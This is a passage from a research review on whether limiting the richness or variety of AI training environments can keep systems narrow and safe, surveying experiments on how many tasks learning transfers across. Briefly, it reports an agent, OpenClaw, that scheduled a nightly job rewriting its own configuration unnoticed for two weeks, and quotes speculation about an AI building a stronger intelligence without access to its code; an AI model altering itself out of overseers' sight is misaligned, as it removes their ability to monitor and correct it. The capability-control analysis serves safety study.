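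Once training is over, what a system knows depends more on what it can access. A model that has never read about viruses can look them up if it has a search engine. In his 2019 report, Drexler argues that information will be missing from a system's outputs if it is missing from the system's inputs both in training and in use. Withholding knowledge from training therefore works only if developers also control what the system can read later.

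### The argument in five premises

The case for keeping AI systems safe by limiting their training environments depends on five premises.

1. Below some level of richness, training does not produce general capabilities.
2. Developers can build useful systems below that level.
3. Developers can tell whether a training environment is above or below it.
4. The limit survives later training, new tools and new information.
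5. The developers who matter keep to the limit.

For plans to withhold knowledge, the first premise is instead that a capable learner can't work out what its developers left out. Either way, the full argument requires all five premises. If each were 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold would be about 33%. A limit that eventually fails might still gain time, though.

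AlphaZero and other game-playing systems are narrow, which supports the idea that some environments are too poor to produce general capabilities. A system that trained on one simple task and could then do many unfamiliar ones would be evidence against this idea, but the models trained on cellular automata did not do this. The problem for the proposal is that developers already use web text, which is evidently rich enough to produce general capabilities. Even if rich environments are rare, keeping systems narrow would mean giving up web text or cutting it down.

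**Useful systems within the limit.** Aguirre's example of a useful narrow system is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. Driving is a harder case. Fairly small systems can drive reasonably well, but Aguirre notes that making them reliable enough for the road takes extensive knowledge of the world. Some work also can't easily be split into bounded tasks. A person reviewing a long book has to keep the whole argument in mind while judging each part. The premise would gain support if narrow systems matched general ones at a wide range of valuable work. Data filtering experiments, which remove chosen material from training data, can show how much less useful a model becomes without those subjects.

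The proposal assumes that developers can know where to set the limit, but predictions so far have been poor. Ngo and Shah had both thought carefully about which environments produce generality, and both changed their minds after GPT-3. Tests after training help, but they can miss abilities that a model could easily gain, like those Gan and Isola reached by random guessing. The best evidence for the assumption would be a measure of richness that developers could calculate before training and that reliably predicted which abilities would emerge. Repeated surprises after training would count against it.

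A limit on a training environment is durable if restoring a missing ability takes about as much effort as teaching it from scratch, and weak if a little more training or a few documents in the prompt can restore it. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 13*, one participant suggested never letting an AI see a programming language. Another replied that understanding structure is probably part of general intelligence, and that the AI might build a stronger intelligence in its own memory without access to its own code.

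Narrow systems may also become general when combined. Drexler wants his services to cover almost every task collectively, and he acknowledges that somebody could combine them into a general agent. Agents can also change themselves after release. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that OpenClaw, an AI agent, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The case shows that testing a system at release may not be enough, although it doesn't show that the agent gained any abilities.

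Limiting one company's training environments does not protect against another company that ignores the limit. *Superintelligence 13* compares capability control to slowing down AI research, because both help only until someone less careful builds an unconstrained system. Predicting compliance requires evidence on whether developers have reasons to accept narrower products and whether outsiders can check what went into a training run.

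### The case for more variety

A training environment that lacks variety can itself be a safety problem. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that never encounters a vase in training and later breaks one because it has not learned that vases are fragile. An AI system may also learn a goal that matches its developers' intentions only under the conditions it trained in. Similarly, hunger helped our ancestors survive when food was scarce, but in rich countries today more people die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation. On this view, developers should make training more varied so that fewer situations are new to the system after release.

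Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended methods can make models more robust, for example by generating varied and difficult test cases. But they say the same methods can also cause failures that are harder to predict as a system moves beyond the situations people have evaluated it in.

The conflict is smaller if one separates variety within a task from variety across tasks. Training a vacuum cleaner in ten thousand different homes would make it less brittle and add little to its general capabilities. But the case of driving suggests that this separation has limits, because at some point a system can become more reliable at one task only by learning about much else. Brittleness also matters less in a system that can do little damage, so a developer who trains a system narrowly has a strong reason to limit what it can affect as well.

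### Whether to keep insights about environments secret

Anyone who wants to set a limit has to know which features of an environment produce general capabilities, and that knowledge would also help anyone who wants to exceed the limit. A commenter on Ngo's 2020 post asked readers with useful insights of this kind not to "shout it from the rooftops". The commenter thought such insights did far more to make AI capable than to make it safe, so sharing them would make unsafe AI more likely to arrive before safe AI.

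Ngo called this sensible but wanted a high threshold for staying silent. He argued that safety research depends more on good ideas than capabilities research does, because computing power drives much of the progress in capabilities and fewer people work on safety. He added that most of the AI researchers who listened to people like him worked on safety anyway. He also thought too few people worked on safety techniques for particular routes to AGI, which is hard if nobody discusses the routes. Finally, he thought secrecy was uncooperative and made a bad impression on other researchers.

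Ngo would have kept quiet about a simple trick that made it much easier to generate random environments, but was willing to discuss the possible importance of training many agents together. Ngo considered this idea a central example of a useful insight about environments. The distinction is therefore between a general direction and a method that others could apply at once.

The commenter's worry applies most to insights that would greatly speed up AI development. If Redwood Research is right to doubt that better environments would do this, keeping them secret would not delay it much. Researchers have also already published many of the main methods, including those behind POET, PAIRED and XLand. Companies could still keep the details of their newest environments secret, but outsiders would then have less evidence for deciding where to set a limit.

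## How many different tasks are needed before learning transfers

The number of tasks is the easiest property of a rich training environment to count, so a developer who wanted to set a limit might start there. Researchers have trained networks while varying only the number of tasks. The networks mostly memorise when there are few tasks, but can do new tasks of the same kind when there are enough. The number needed in these experiments has ranged from about three thousand to tens of thousands.

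### Levels of a video game

In the 2010s, researchers usually tested a reinforcement learning agent on the levels it had trained on, so an agent could score well by memorising them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this affected scores. It introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels, in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin on the far right.

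Each agent trained on a fixed set of levels for 256 million steps, regardless of the set's size, and then played new levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that agents solved with a shallow network and with a deeper one.

| Training levels | Shallow, training levels | Shallow, new levels | Deeper, training levels | Deeper, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
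| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

The deeper network needed 4,000 training levels to bring the gap in performance between old and new levels below two points, and the shallow one needed 16,000. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on the network as well as the game. With only 500 levels, standard regularisation techniques also narrowed the gap, and making the agent sometimes act at random helped even more.

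Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment with random mazes. These mazes have no loops, so following the wall would solve any of them, given enough time. But agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and only 68% of new ones. Agents needed about 64,000 training mazes before the two success rates were within one percentage point of each other. Even when one simple rule solves every task, agents may need to train on a great many tasks to learn that rule or an equally good one.

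In a harder version of CoinRun, with several coins per level, adding levels eventually improved the agents' training scores too. Their average training score rose from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. The researchers suggest that the easier levels in a large set act as a curriculum for the harder ones.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to Procgen, a set of 16 games, with 100 to 100,000 training levels per game. Agents overfitted small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. In another test, agents always played the same levels in the same order and moved on only after a success, much as people play commercial games. Most became competent at the first several levels, but when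 the researchers switched to a random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Each Procgen agent was trained and tested on a single game. Even an agent with no gap between its training and test scores would have shown only what Chollet calls local generalization.

### Many kinds of task in one network

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained Gato, a single transformer with 1.2 billion weights, on 604 tasks as different as playing Atari games, navigating a 3D world and stacking blocks with a robot arm. They also trained it on text and captioned images. Gato learned the tasks by imitating records of other agents, most of them specialists in one task. It reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks.

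That figure measures skill at the training tasks. To measure transfer, Reed and colleagues withheld four tasks from the training set and later trained a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared versions pretrained on the full training set, only on related tasks, or only on text and images with a version that had no pretraining.

For two of the tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and a simulated assembly job, training on everything worked best and training on related tasks came second. Training on only text and images did not help with the pole and made the assembly results worse. For the third task, collecting apples in the 3D world, training on other tasks in that world was enough, and adding the remaining data brought no visible benefit. On the fourth, Atari boxing, the network with no prior training seemed to do best. The researchers suspect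 this is because boxing looks too different from the other games.

Gato showed the strongest transfer on the real robot arm, which in training had only stacked a red block on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some in simulation, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network that learned the new task from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts.

Gato learned hundreds of skills in one network, but those skills transferred mainly to tasks closely related to the training tasks. Its 604 training tasks were also less varied than the count suggests, since 254 of them came from the same 3D world. Reed and colleagues changed the kind and amount of data together, so their comparison can't show how many tasks are needed for transfer.

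### A problem with a known best answer

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied a problem simple enough that they could calculate the best possible answers. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The network receives up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight random inputs, $x$, and a result

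$$y=w\cdot x+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2=0.25$. The network has to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the examples before it. Its weights stay fixed while it does this, so it can only succeed through in-context learning.

The researchers trained the network on only $M$ hidden lists, drawn at random before training. The inputs and the noise were new every time, so $M$ was the only limit on variety. The researchers could then test the network on hidden lists it had never encountered.

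Training penalises the squared error. Given the earlier examples $S$, the answer with the lowest expected penalty is the average of $y$ given $S$. The noise averages to zero, so the best answer is $\hat w\cdot x$, where $\hat w$ is the average of $w$ given $S$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a list $w$ after the examples is

$$p(w\mid S)\propto p(w)\,\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w\cdot x_j)^2\Bigr).$$

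All that remains is to choose $p(w)$, the probability of each list before any examples arrive.

Suppose $w$ must be one of the $M$ training lists $w_1,\ldots,w_M$, all equally likely. Write $E_i=\sum_j(y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2$ for how badly list $i$ fits the examples. The average is then

$$\hat w_{\text{memory}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}.$$

This memorising predictor takes a weighted average of the stored lists, with nearly all the weight on those that fit best. No predictor can do better on the training tasks.

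Now suppose $w$ can be any list at all, with each number drawn from a standard bell curve. Then $p(w)\propto e^{-|w|^2/2}$, and the probability of $w$ after the examples is proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Bigl[\sum_j (y_j-w\cdot x_j)^2+\sigma^2|w|^2\Bigr]\Bigr).$$

This is another bell curve, so its average lies at its peak, where the bracket is smallest. Let $X$ be the table with one row of inputs per example and $\mathbf y$ the column of results. Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives $(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)\,w=X^{\top}\mathbf y$, and so

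$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}\mathbf y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Statisticians know this method as ridge regression. It stores no tasks and is the best predictor for tasks in general.

The difference is visible in a case with one hidden number, $w$. If the only training tasks are $w=1$ and $w=-1$, and a new task has $w=0.4$, two noiseless examples from the new task might be $x=1,\ y=0.4$ and $x=2,\ y=0.8$. The memorising predictor's estimate of $w$ is 1.00, because 1 fits these examples much better than −1. Ridge regression gives an estimate of $2.0/(5+0.25)$, or about 0.38.

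### The threshold and what moves it

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor. It did as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks increased, its predictions gradually became closer to those of ridge regression, and with enough training tasks they matched closely on new tasks.

Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by giving the network more examples of the same tasks. The extra examples helped it memorise when there were fewer than about 16,000 ($2^{14}$) tasks, but brought it closer to ridge regression when there were about 33,000 ($2^{15}$) or more. The change occurred in this range whether the researchers doubled the number of training steps or the number of examples per step. On tasks halfway between two training tasks, a network trained on 32 tasks did as badly as the memorising predictor,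 while one trained on $2^{15}$ did as well as ridge regression.

Above the threshold, training settles on the general solution even though the narrow, memorising predictor has a lower loss on the training tasks. This is the reverse of Ngo's worry that training will get stuck at a narrow solution.

In a larger network, the threshold rose from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks to $2^{15}$ and then $2^{16}$ as the hidden lists grew from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, a modest increase given that the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length of the list. Stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. A smaller network had a threshold of only about 2,900 tasks, and making that network deeper or wider raised it, presumably because a bigger network has more room to memorise.

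Training time matters too. Below the threshold, the small network first approached ridge regression, then moved away from it as it began to memorise the training tasks. This reversal came later when there were more tasks. Above the threshold it did not happen, even with four times as much training.

### Why more tasks favour the general solution

Later work has found the same pattern in other problems. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that the change from memorising to generalising is very robust across settings. One likely cause is that the two solutions form at different speeds. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds that more variety slows memorisation, while the part of the network that generalises forms in about the same time however many tasks there are. Above a certain number of tasks, the network therefore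 learns to generalise before it memorises. A second, higher threshold probably reflects a limit on how many separate tasks the network can represent and retrieve.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive a threshold from the data alone. Each training document in their model consists of $T$ words about one of $D$ topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for the $K$ words of the vocabulary. A network can learn the $D$ topics and work out which one a document belongs to. Or it can learn a rule that works for any topic: after $t$ words, of which $C_a$ were the word $a$, predict $a$ next with probability

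$$\frac{C_a+1}{t+K}.$$

The topics contain about $DK$ numbers, so a network needs more than about $DK/T$ documents to learn them. The general rule takes about

$$N_{\text{general}}=\frac{K^2}{2\,T\,G}$$

documents, where $G$ is how much the rule improves on treating all words as equally likely. The number of topics does not appear in this formula. If $D$ is much larger than $K/2G$, the network learns the general rule first. With 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words, for example, it takes about 128 documents before there are as many training words as numbers to learn. Doubling the topics doubles that figure and leaves the general rule as easy to learn as before. Small transformers followed these predictions closely.

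But in this theory the general solution is temporary. Once the training data is large enough, the network learns the specific topics and gets worse at new ones, unless its size or training budget is too limited. Raventós and colleagues found no such reversal above their threshold. Their networks may have been too small, or their training too short, to store tens of thousands of tasks, though quadrupling the small network's training did not cause a reversal.

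In another theoretical study, *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many, and problems with more dimensions need more tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), also theoretical, compares two kinds of learner. Training on more tasks narrowed the performance gap between training tasks and new tasks for both, but one became less accurate on the training tasks.

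### Learning to learn

A network that handles new regression tasks has learned one method. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) asked when a network learns a method that works on quite different data. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made each new task by scrambling all the images with one random linear transformation and shuffling the labels, so the label "3" might go with scrambled sevens. The transformer received a series of images with their labels and had to label the next image.

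Kirsch and colleagues observed three stages as the number of tasks grew. With few tasks, the network memorised them and gave its best answers from the first image. With more tasks, it used the early examples to identify which training task it had been given, so its answers improved over the series, but only on tasks from training. With at least $2^{13}$, or 8,192, tasks and a large enough network, it in effect became a learning algorithm, and its answers also improved over the series on tasks that were not in training.

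This algorithm also worked on images other than handwritten digits. The network had trained only on digits, but after 99 examples of an unfamiliar task, it correctly labelled 74% of scrambled digits and 62% of scrambled pictures of clothing. Random guessing would get 10%, and a network trained in the usual way on the same 99 examples got 70% and 51%. The learned algorithm was much weaker on small colour photographs, at 19%. It transferred more broadly than Procgen agents did, but every test still involved sorting images into ten classes.

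Too many tasks could also delay learning. The loss often stayed almost flat for a long time before the network suddenly learned to learn, in one case after about 35,000 steps. More tasks made this plateau longer, and some networks were still on it when training ended. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that a little memorisation is a useful first step, and that a very large number of tasks makes it harder to memorise. When they used the same arrangement of labels for part of every batch, the plateau disappeared and the network still generalised. The number of tasks that helps therefore depends partly on whether training includes an easier task.

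A network's capacity to remember examples mattered more than its number of weights. Older recurrent networks, which compress all their input into a small memory, did much worse than transformers until that memory was enlarged.

### Separating layouts, objects and structure

All these experiments increase the number of tasks by adding more of the same kind. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces Banyan, a simulated world in which three kinds of difference between tasks can be varied separately. An agent moves around a six-by-six grid and makes a goal object out of other objects. For example, it might have to combine a ball with a key, transform the result, and combine that with a third object. The agent observes the whole grid and a description of the goal, but has to discover the recipe. Some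 wrong combinations use up an object it needs and end the attempt with a penalty.

Tasks can differ in their layout (mainly where the walls are), in the objects the recipe uses, and in the recipe's structure (which steps it has and which must come first). Combining a given pair of objects produces the same result in every task.

Unlike Raventós and colleagues, who tested networks with fixed weights, Seth and colleagues kept training their agents when the tasks changed. An agent trained for 100 million steps on one task distribution and then for another 100 million on a second. If $S_{\text{start}}(d_i)$ and $S_{\text{end}}(d_i)$ are the success rates at the start and end of training on distribution $d_i$, the transfer gap is

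$$\Delta_i=S_{\text{start}}(d_i)-S_{\text{end}}(d_{i-1}).$$

A gap of zero means the agent started on the new tasks at the level it had reached on the old ones. To measure retention, the researchers retested the agent on an old distribution after later training, and subtracted its success rate at the end of training on that distribution from its new success rate. A negative result means the agent has forgotten something.

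The researchers varied one property of the first distribution at a time, using between 1 and 10,000 layouts or choices of objects, or between 1 and 256 structures. The second distribution always contained new examples of the same property. More variety of any kind brought the gap closer to zero with two quite different learning algorithms. One of these algorithms predicts how much reward each action will bring. Agents trained with it made smaller prediction errors at the moment of the change if their training had been more varied.

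Agents' retention of the first distribution, by contrast, improved markedly with more structures but showed no visible change with more layouts or more objects. Seth and colleagues explain that an agent that knows the order of steps for one structure can reuse it in any layout and with any objects, whereas each new structure needs its own order. An agent therefore has to learn much more to handle many structures. This pattern may not be general, because in a second simulated world, where the agent pushes a point around continuously, more variety in objects alone improved retention from about −0.8 to about zero.

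The next experiment extended the series to ten distributions. Each contained $n$ layouts and $n$ structures, with $n$ ranging from 1 to 256, so the most varied distributions held 65,536 combinations of the deepest recipes with layouts. Again, greater variety brought the gap at each change close to zero. But the agents trained with the most variety almost stopped improving. With $n=16$, the success rate at the end of each distribution rose from 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With $n=256$, it rose only from 0.79 on the third to 0.81 on the tenth. Between these two settings, every doubling of $n$ lowered the final success rate.

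The agents given the most variety still improved on the first distribution, where their success rose from 0.77 to 0.93 over the whole series, though they never practised it again. Seth and colleagues infer that later training improved the agents' skill at what the distributions have in common, while the agents lost the ability to learn what was specific to each new one. They suggest that what an agent learns early may shape everything it learns afterwards, but they have not tested this.

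Lack of practice could be a simpler explanation. Agents trained for 100 million steps on every distribution, which leaves about 1,500 steps, or six attempts of maximum length, for each of 65,536 combinations. But this can't fully explain the result, because on the first distribution the agents with $n=256$ did better than those with $n=16$ despite far less practice per task. The experiment does not rule out that longer training on each distribution would have restored the improvement.

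The researchers also tried larger networks, a transformer, occasionally returning to old distributions, and continually replacing little-used parts of the network, but none of these remedies worked. Giving each distribution its own output layer failed too, and the agents also lost their good retention. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, the world of random physics problems that Matthews and colleagues built. The researchers tried these remedies one at a time, mostly with only three runs per setting, and they leave open whether a vastly larger network would behave differently.

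This result complicates plans to train agents on an endless supply of new tasks, which requires them to keep learning from each new batch. Here, the variety that made each change of tasks easy also left the agents learning less from the new tasks.

### From toy problems to large models

None of these thresholds can be converted into a number for language models. In the regression experiment, each task is a list of eight numbers, so one can count the tasks. Raventós and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure its variety. A corpus with a billion pages might contain a million tasks or a thousand, depending on how one divides it.

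The numbers also measure only one kind of variety. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that researchers use the same phrase for the number of tasks within a class, such as linear functions, and for the number of classes. The regression threshold counts tasks within one class. A network that passes it can solve any linear task of the right size, but its training did not select for the ability to fit a quadratic curve. Mixing classes may also speed up training. The same paper cites an experiment in which networks trained on several classes of function together left the initial plateau sooner than networks trained on each class separately.

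If anything carries over to language models, it is the relation between the training tasks and the tasks a network can do. About 33,000 lists were enough for a network to handle an unlimited number of others. If language models behave similarly, a task's absence from the training data is only weak evidence that a model can't do it. Raventós and colleagues suggest that models may solve many language tasks that are quite unlike their training text. Below the threshold, more data about the same tasks made the network worse at new ones, so the size of a data set is a poor guide to how general a network trained on it will be.

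A developer who wants to keep a system narrow would find it hard to set a cap on the number of tasks, even in the regression problem. A cap of 10,000 tasks would be below the threshold for the larger of the two main networks but above the threshold for the smaller one, so it would restrict only the larger network. Staying below the threshold would not guarantee that a network stays narrow either, because the larger network, when trained on only a few hundred tasks, already did better on new tasks than memorisation alone would allow.

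## Which kinds of variety matter when language models are trained as agents

A language model has already learned from an enormous variety of text before developers train it as an agent, whereas the small networks that learn regression or mazes start untrained. Developers then train the model with RL in task environments such as a web shop, a code repository or a simulated office, where a program or another model scores what it does. These environments cover far fewer situations than the text did. Training in them could widen the model's abilities by teaching it to act, or narrow them by fitting it to a handful of environments.

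Most of the experiments on this question use a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model attempts the same task several times, and attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, receives the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{sd}(R)},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation cover the whole group of attempts. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in the others less likely. If two attempts out of eight succeed, and success earns 1 and failure 0, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The standard version adds a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but the reward does nothing to protect abilities that the task doesn't use.

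### Training in one environment and testing in others

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, measured what happens to those other abilities. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a description. In ALFWorld, it does household chores, such as finding two knives and putting them in a drawer. In SciWorld, it does laboratory tasks, such as finding out whether an unknown substance conducts electricity. In Sokoban, an abstract puzzle on a six-by-six grid, it pushes a box to a target and can get the box permanently stuck.

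The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so it had almost no skill there to lose. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting versions. The first had 20 steps of RL in WebShop. The second learned by imitation, mostly from expert demonstrations in SciWorld and partly from a model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The researchers then trained each version for 150 steps of RL in a single environment, repeating every run with three random seeds. The table gives the second version's success rates in percent.

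| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every agent improved greatly in its own environment and got worse in the other three. The average loss in those three was 2.2 points after training in SciWorld, 3.7 after Sokoban, 4.7 after WebShop and 6.7 after ALFWorld. Training in ALFWorld nearly halved the success rate in SciWorld, even though the agent walks between rooms and handles objects in both. Training in Sokoban, a box puzzle, lowered it less. Neither a training environment's realism nor its similarity to the test environment predicted how much performance the agent would keep.

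For each test environment, Liu and colleagues rank the agents trained in other environments, then add up each agent's ranks, so a lower total is better. Training in SciWorld scores 3, in Sokoban 5, in WebShop 6 and in ALFWorld 8. These totals ignore the size of the differences, and Sokoban's good result depends on the starting version. Sokoban and ALFWorld tie when training starts from the first version, which the researchers did not train in SciWorld. Training in Sokoban or ALFWorld cut the success rate in WebShop from 34.4% to about 15%.

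The ALFWorld agents also learned the most in their own environment, so they may have lost more elsewhere because they changed more. To test this, the researchers trained some agents for longer. With twice as many steps, the Sokoban agents nearly doubled their gain at Sokoban and still ranked ahead of the ALFWorld and WebShop agents overall. But their success rate in SciWorld fell to 9.7%, slightly below the ALFWorld agents' rate, so the amount of training seems to explain some of the difference.

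### Detail and planning

Liu and colleagues explain the ranking by two properties of the training environment. State information richness is the amount of information an agent has to process at each step, and they measure it by the average number of characters in the text that describes the current state. Planning complexity is the difficulty of putting together a long sequence of actions. To measure it, they let the second starting version make 128 attempts in each environment and averaged the number of steps, counting every failure as 50 steps, the maximum. If a share $p$ of attempts succeeds, in $L$ steps on average, the score is

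$$pL+50\,(1-p).$$

| Training environment | Characters per state | Planning score | Sum of ranks (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

The two best environments score fairly high on both properties. WebShop has long product pages but needs little planning, and ALFWorld needs planning but has short descriptions. But with only four environments, many other pairs of properties would also fit the ranking, and three of the four planning scores are within two steps of each other. The planning score also combines how often an agent succeeds with how many steps it takes, so an agent that solves a task in 10 steps one time in five scores 42, the same as one that always solves it in 42 steps.

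The character count is no better as a measure of information, because it depends on how the state is written. The researchers first gave the model the Sokoban puzzle as a grid of symbols, but the model learned little, so they switched to a list of coordinates for every wall, box and target, which takes far more characters to describe the same puzzle.

They regard this evidence as indicative, and followed it with an experiment that changed only one property of the environment. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to what the agent read. In ALFWorld, the text might mention a rusty spoon unrelated to the agent's task. WebShop pages included advertisements, and Sokoban states included broken crates that the agent could never reach. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. The table shows the average success rate in environments the agent had not trained in.

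| Starting version | Trained in | Before RL | After ordinary RL | After RL with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| First | WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| First | Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| Second | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Second | WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Second | Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

The added text improved the average result in all six cases, though it made the agent worse in three of the fifteen individual comparisons behind these averages. Every average still remained below its value before RL. Too much text made the training tasks hard to learn, and too little had no visible effect.

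Liu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that richer states help. However, they added clutter, which lengthens a description without telling the agent anything it can use. The agent probably learned to pick out the relevant parts of a long text, a skill that all four environments need. The experiment doesn't show whether useful detail has the same effect.

How the agent solves its tasks matters as much as the environment does. In the runs above, the model wrote out its reasoning before each action. When the researchers turned off this reasoning during training and testing, so that the model went directly from situation to action, agents trained in ALFWorld from the second version succeeded in WebShop 1.0% of the time instead of 30.5%. Agents trained from the first version did slightly better in ALFWorld without reasoning, succeeding 77% of the time instead of 73%.

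### When training elsewhere helps

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found small gains where Liu and colleagues found losses. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, they trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. Success in the training environment rose by about 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger. In the other environments it rose by 3.3 and 3.4 points on average.

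Both studies include ALFWorld and WebShop, but their results for that pair differ. After training in ALFWorld, Xi and colleagues' larger model improved in WebShop from 28.6 to 34.3, while both of Liu and colleagues' versions got worse there. The studies used different models and scoring, but a likely reason for the disagreement is what each model had learned beforehand. Liu and colleagues' first version got its WebShop skill from 20 steps of training, and a half-learned skill may be easy to overwrite. Xi and colleagues started from models with no special training in any of the five environments, so general habits of acting in steps could still help those models. When Xi and colleagues trained a model in WebShop until it stopped improving and then trained it in a crafting game called TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by varying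 how well a model has learned the first environment.

The averages also hide large effects in both directions. Training the larger model in SearchQA, where an agent answers questions with the help of a search engine, raised its WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. Xi and colleagues traced the improvement to better searching. Before training, the agent tended to paste the whole instruction into the search box, but afterward it searched for the key details. Training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, cut the WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, and the researchers concluded that the agent had come to depend on it.

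Adding a second environment therefore did not always make an agent more general. A model trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, and further training in BabyAI lowered that score to 23.0. The order of training also mattered. Training in BabyAI before SearchQA gave scores 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10.0 points higher in ALFWorld than the reverse order, perhaps because BabyAI gives more feedback and is therefore easier to start with. Training on all five environments together gave good results in all five, but left none for testing transfer.

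Training transferred much better across difficulty levels than across environments. Training the larger model only on the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. By Chollet's standard this is still local generalization, so a gain this large could make an agent look far more general than it is.

### Transfer between mathematics, code and other subjects

In many RL tasks the model gets one question and gives one answer, with no environment to explore. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared models given extra training in mathematics. Most improved at mathematics but not much at other subjects. When the researchers trained one model on the same mathematical material by different methods, RL preserved its other abilities better than imitating written solutions did.

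Liu and colleagues found a related trade-off in the imitation stage that produced their second version. It helped the model keep the skills it covered during later training, but made another skill easier to lose. The stage included examples from ALFWorld but none from Sokoban. After later training in WebShop, success in ALFWorld fell by 22% of its starting value with the imitation stage, compared with 58% without it. Success in Sokoban rose by 2% without the stage but fell by 36% with it.

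In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models with RL on six subjects. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they trained on other subjects. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mostly improved only with direct training. The researchers link this difference to pretraining data, which includes far more mathematics, code and science. If they are right, RL on one subject can improve performance on another when pretraining has already made the needed abilities easy to bring out. Gan and Isola's experiments with random weight changes also suggest this.

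This may be why single-question training seems to transfer more easily than training in interactive environments. Mathematics and chemistry questions reach the model in the same form, and it answers both in text. An agent that moves from BabyAI to WebShop faces new commands, feedback and ways for its actions to fail, and its training may have taught it to expect those of BabyAI.

### Realistic workplaces and abstract puzzles

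Some developers nevertheless argue that training environments should resemble real jobs. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company that sells computer parts. The agent works in customer support, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records of customers, orders, products and policies. To answer one customer, it might have to look up an order, check which parts are compatible, and work out whether a warranty still applies. Experts wrote a list of requirements for each task, and a language model checked which ones the final answer met. The reward was the share of requirements met.

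The researchers trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion weights, in one pass over 1,000 of these tasks. It then met every requirement on 36.8% of new tasks from the same company, up from 25.4% before training. It also improved on outside tests.
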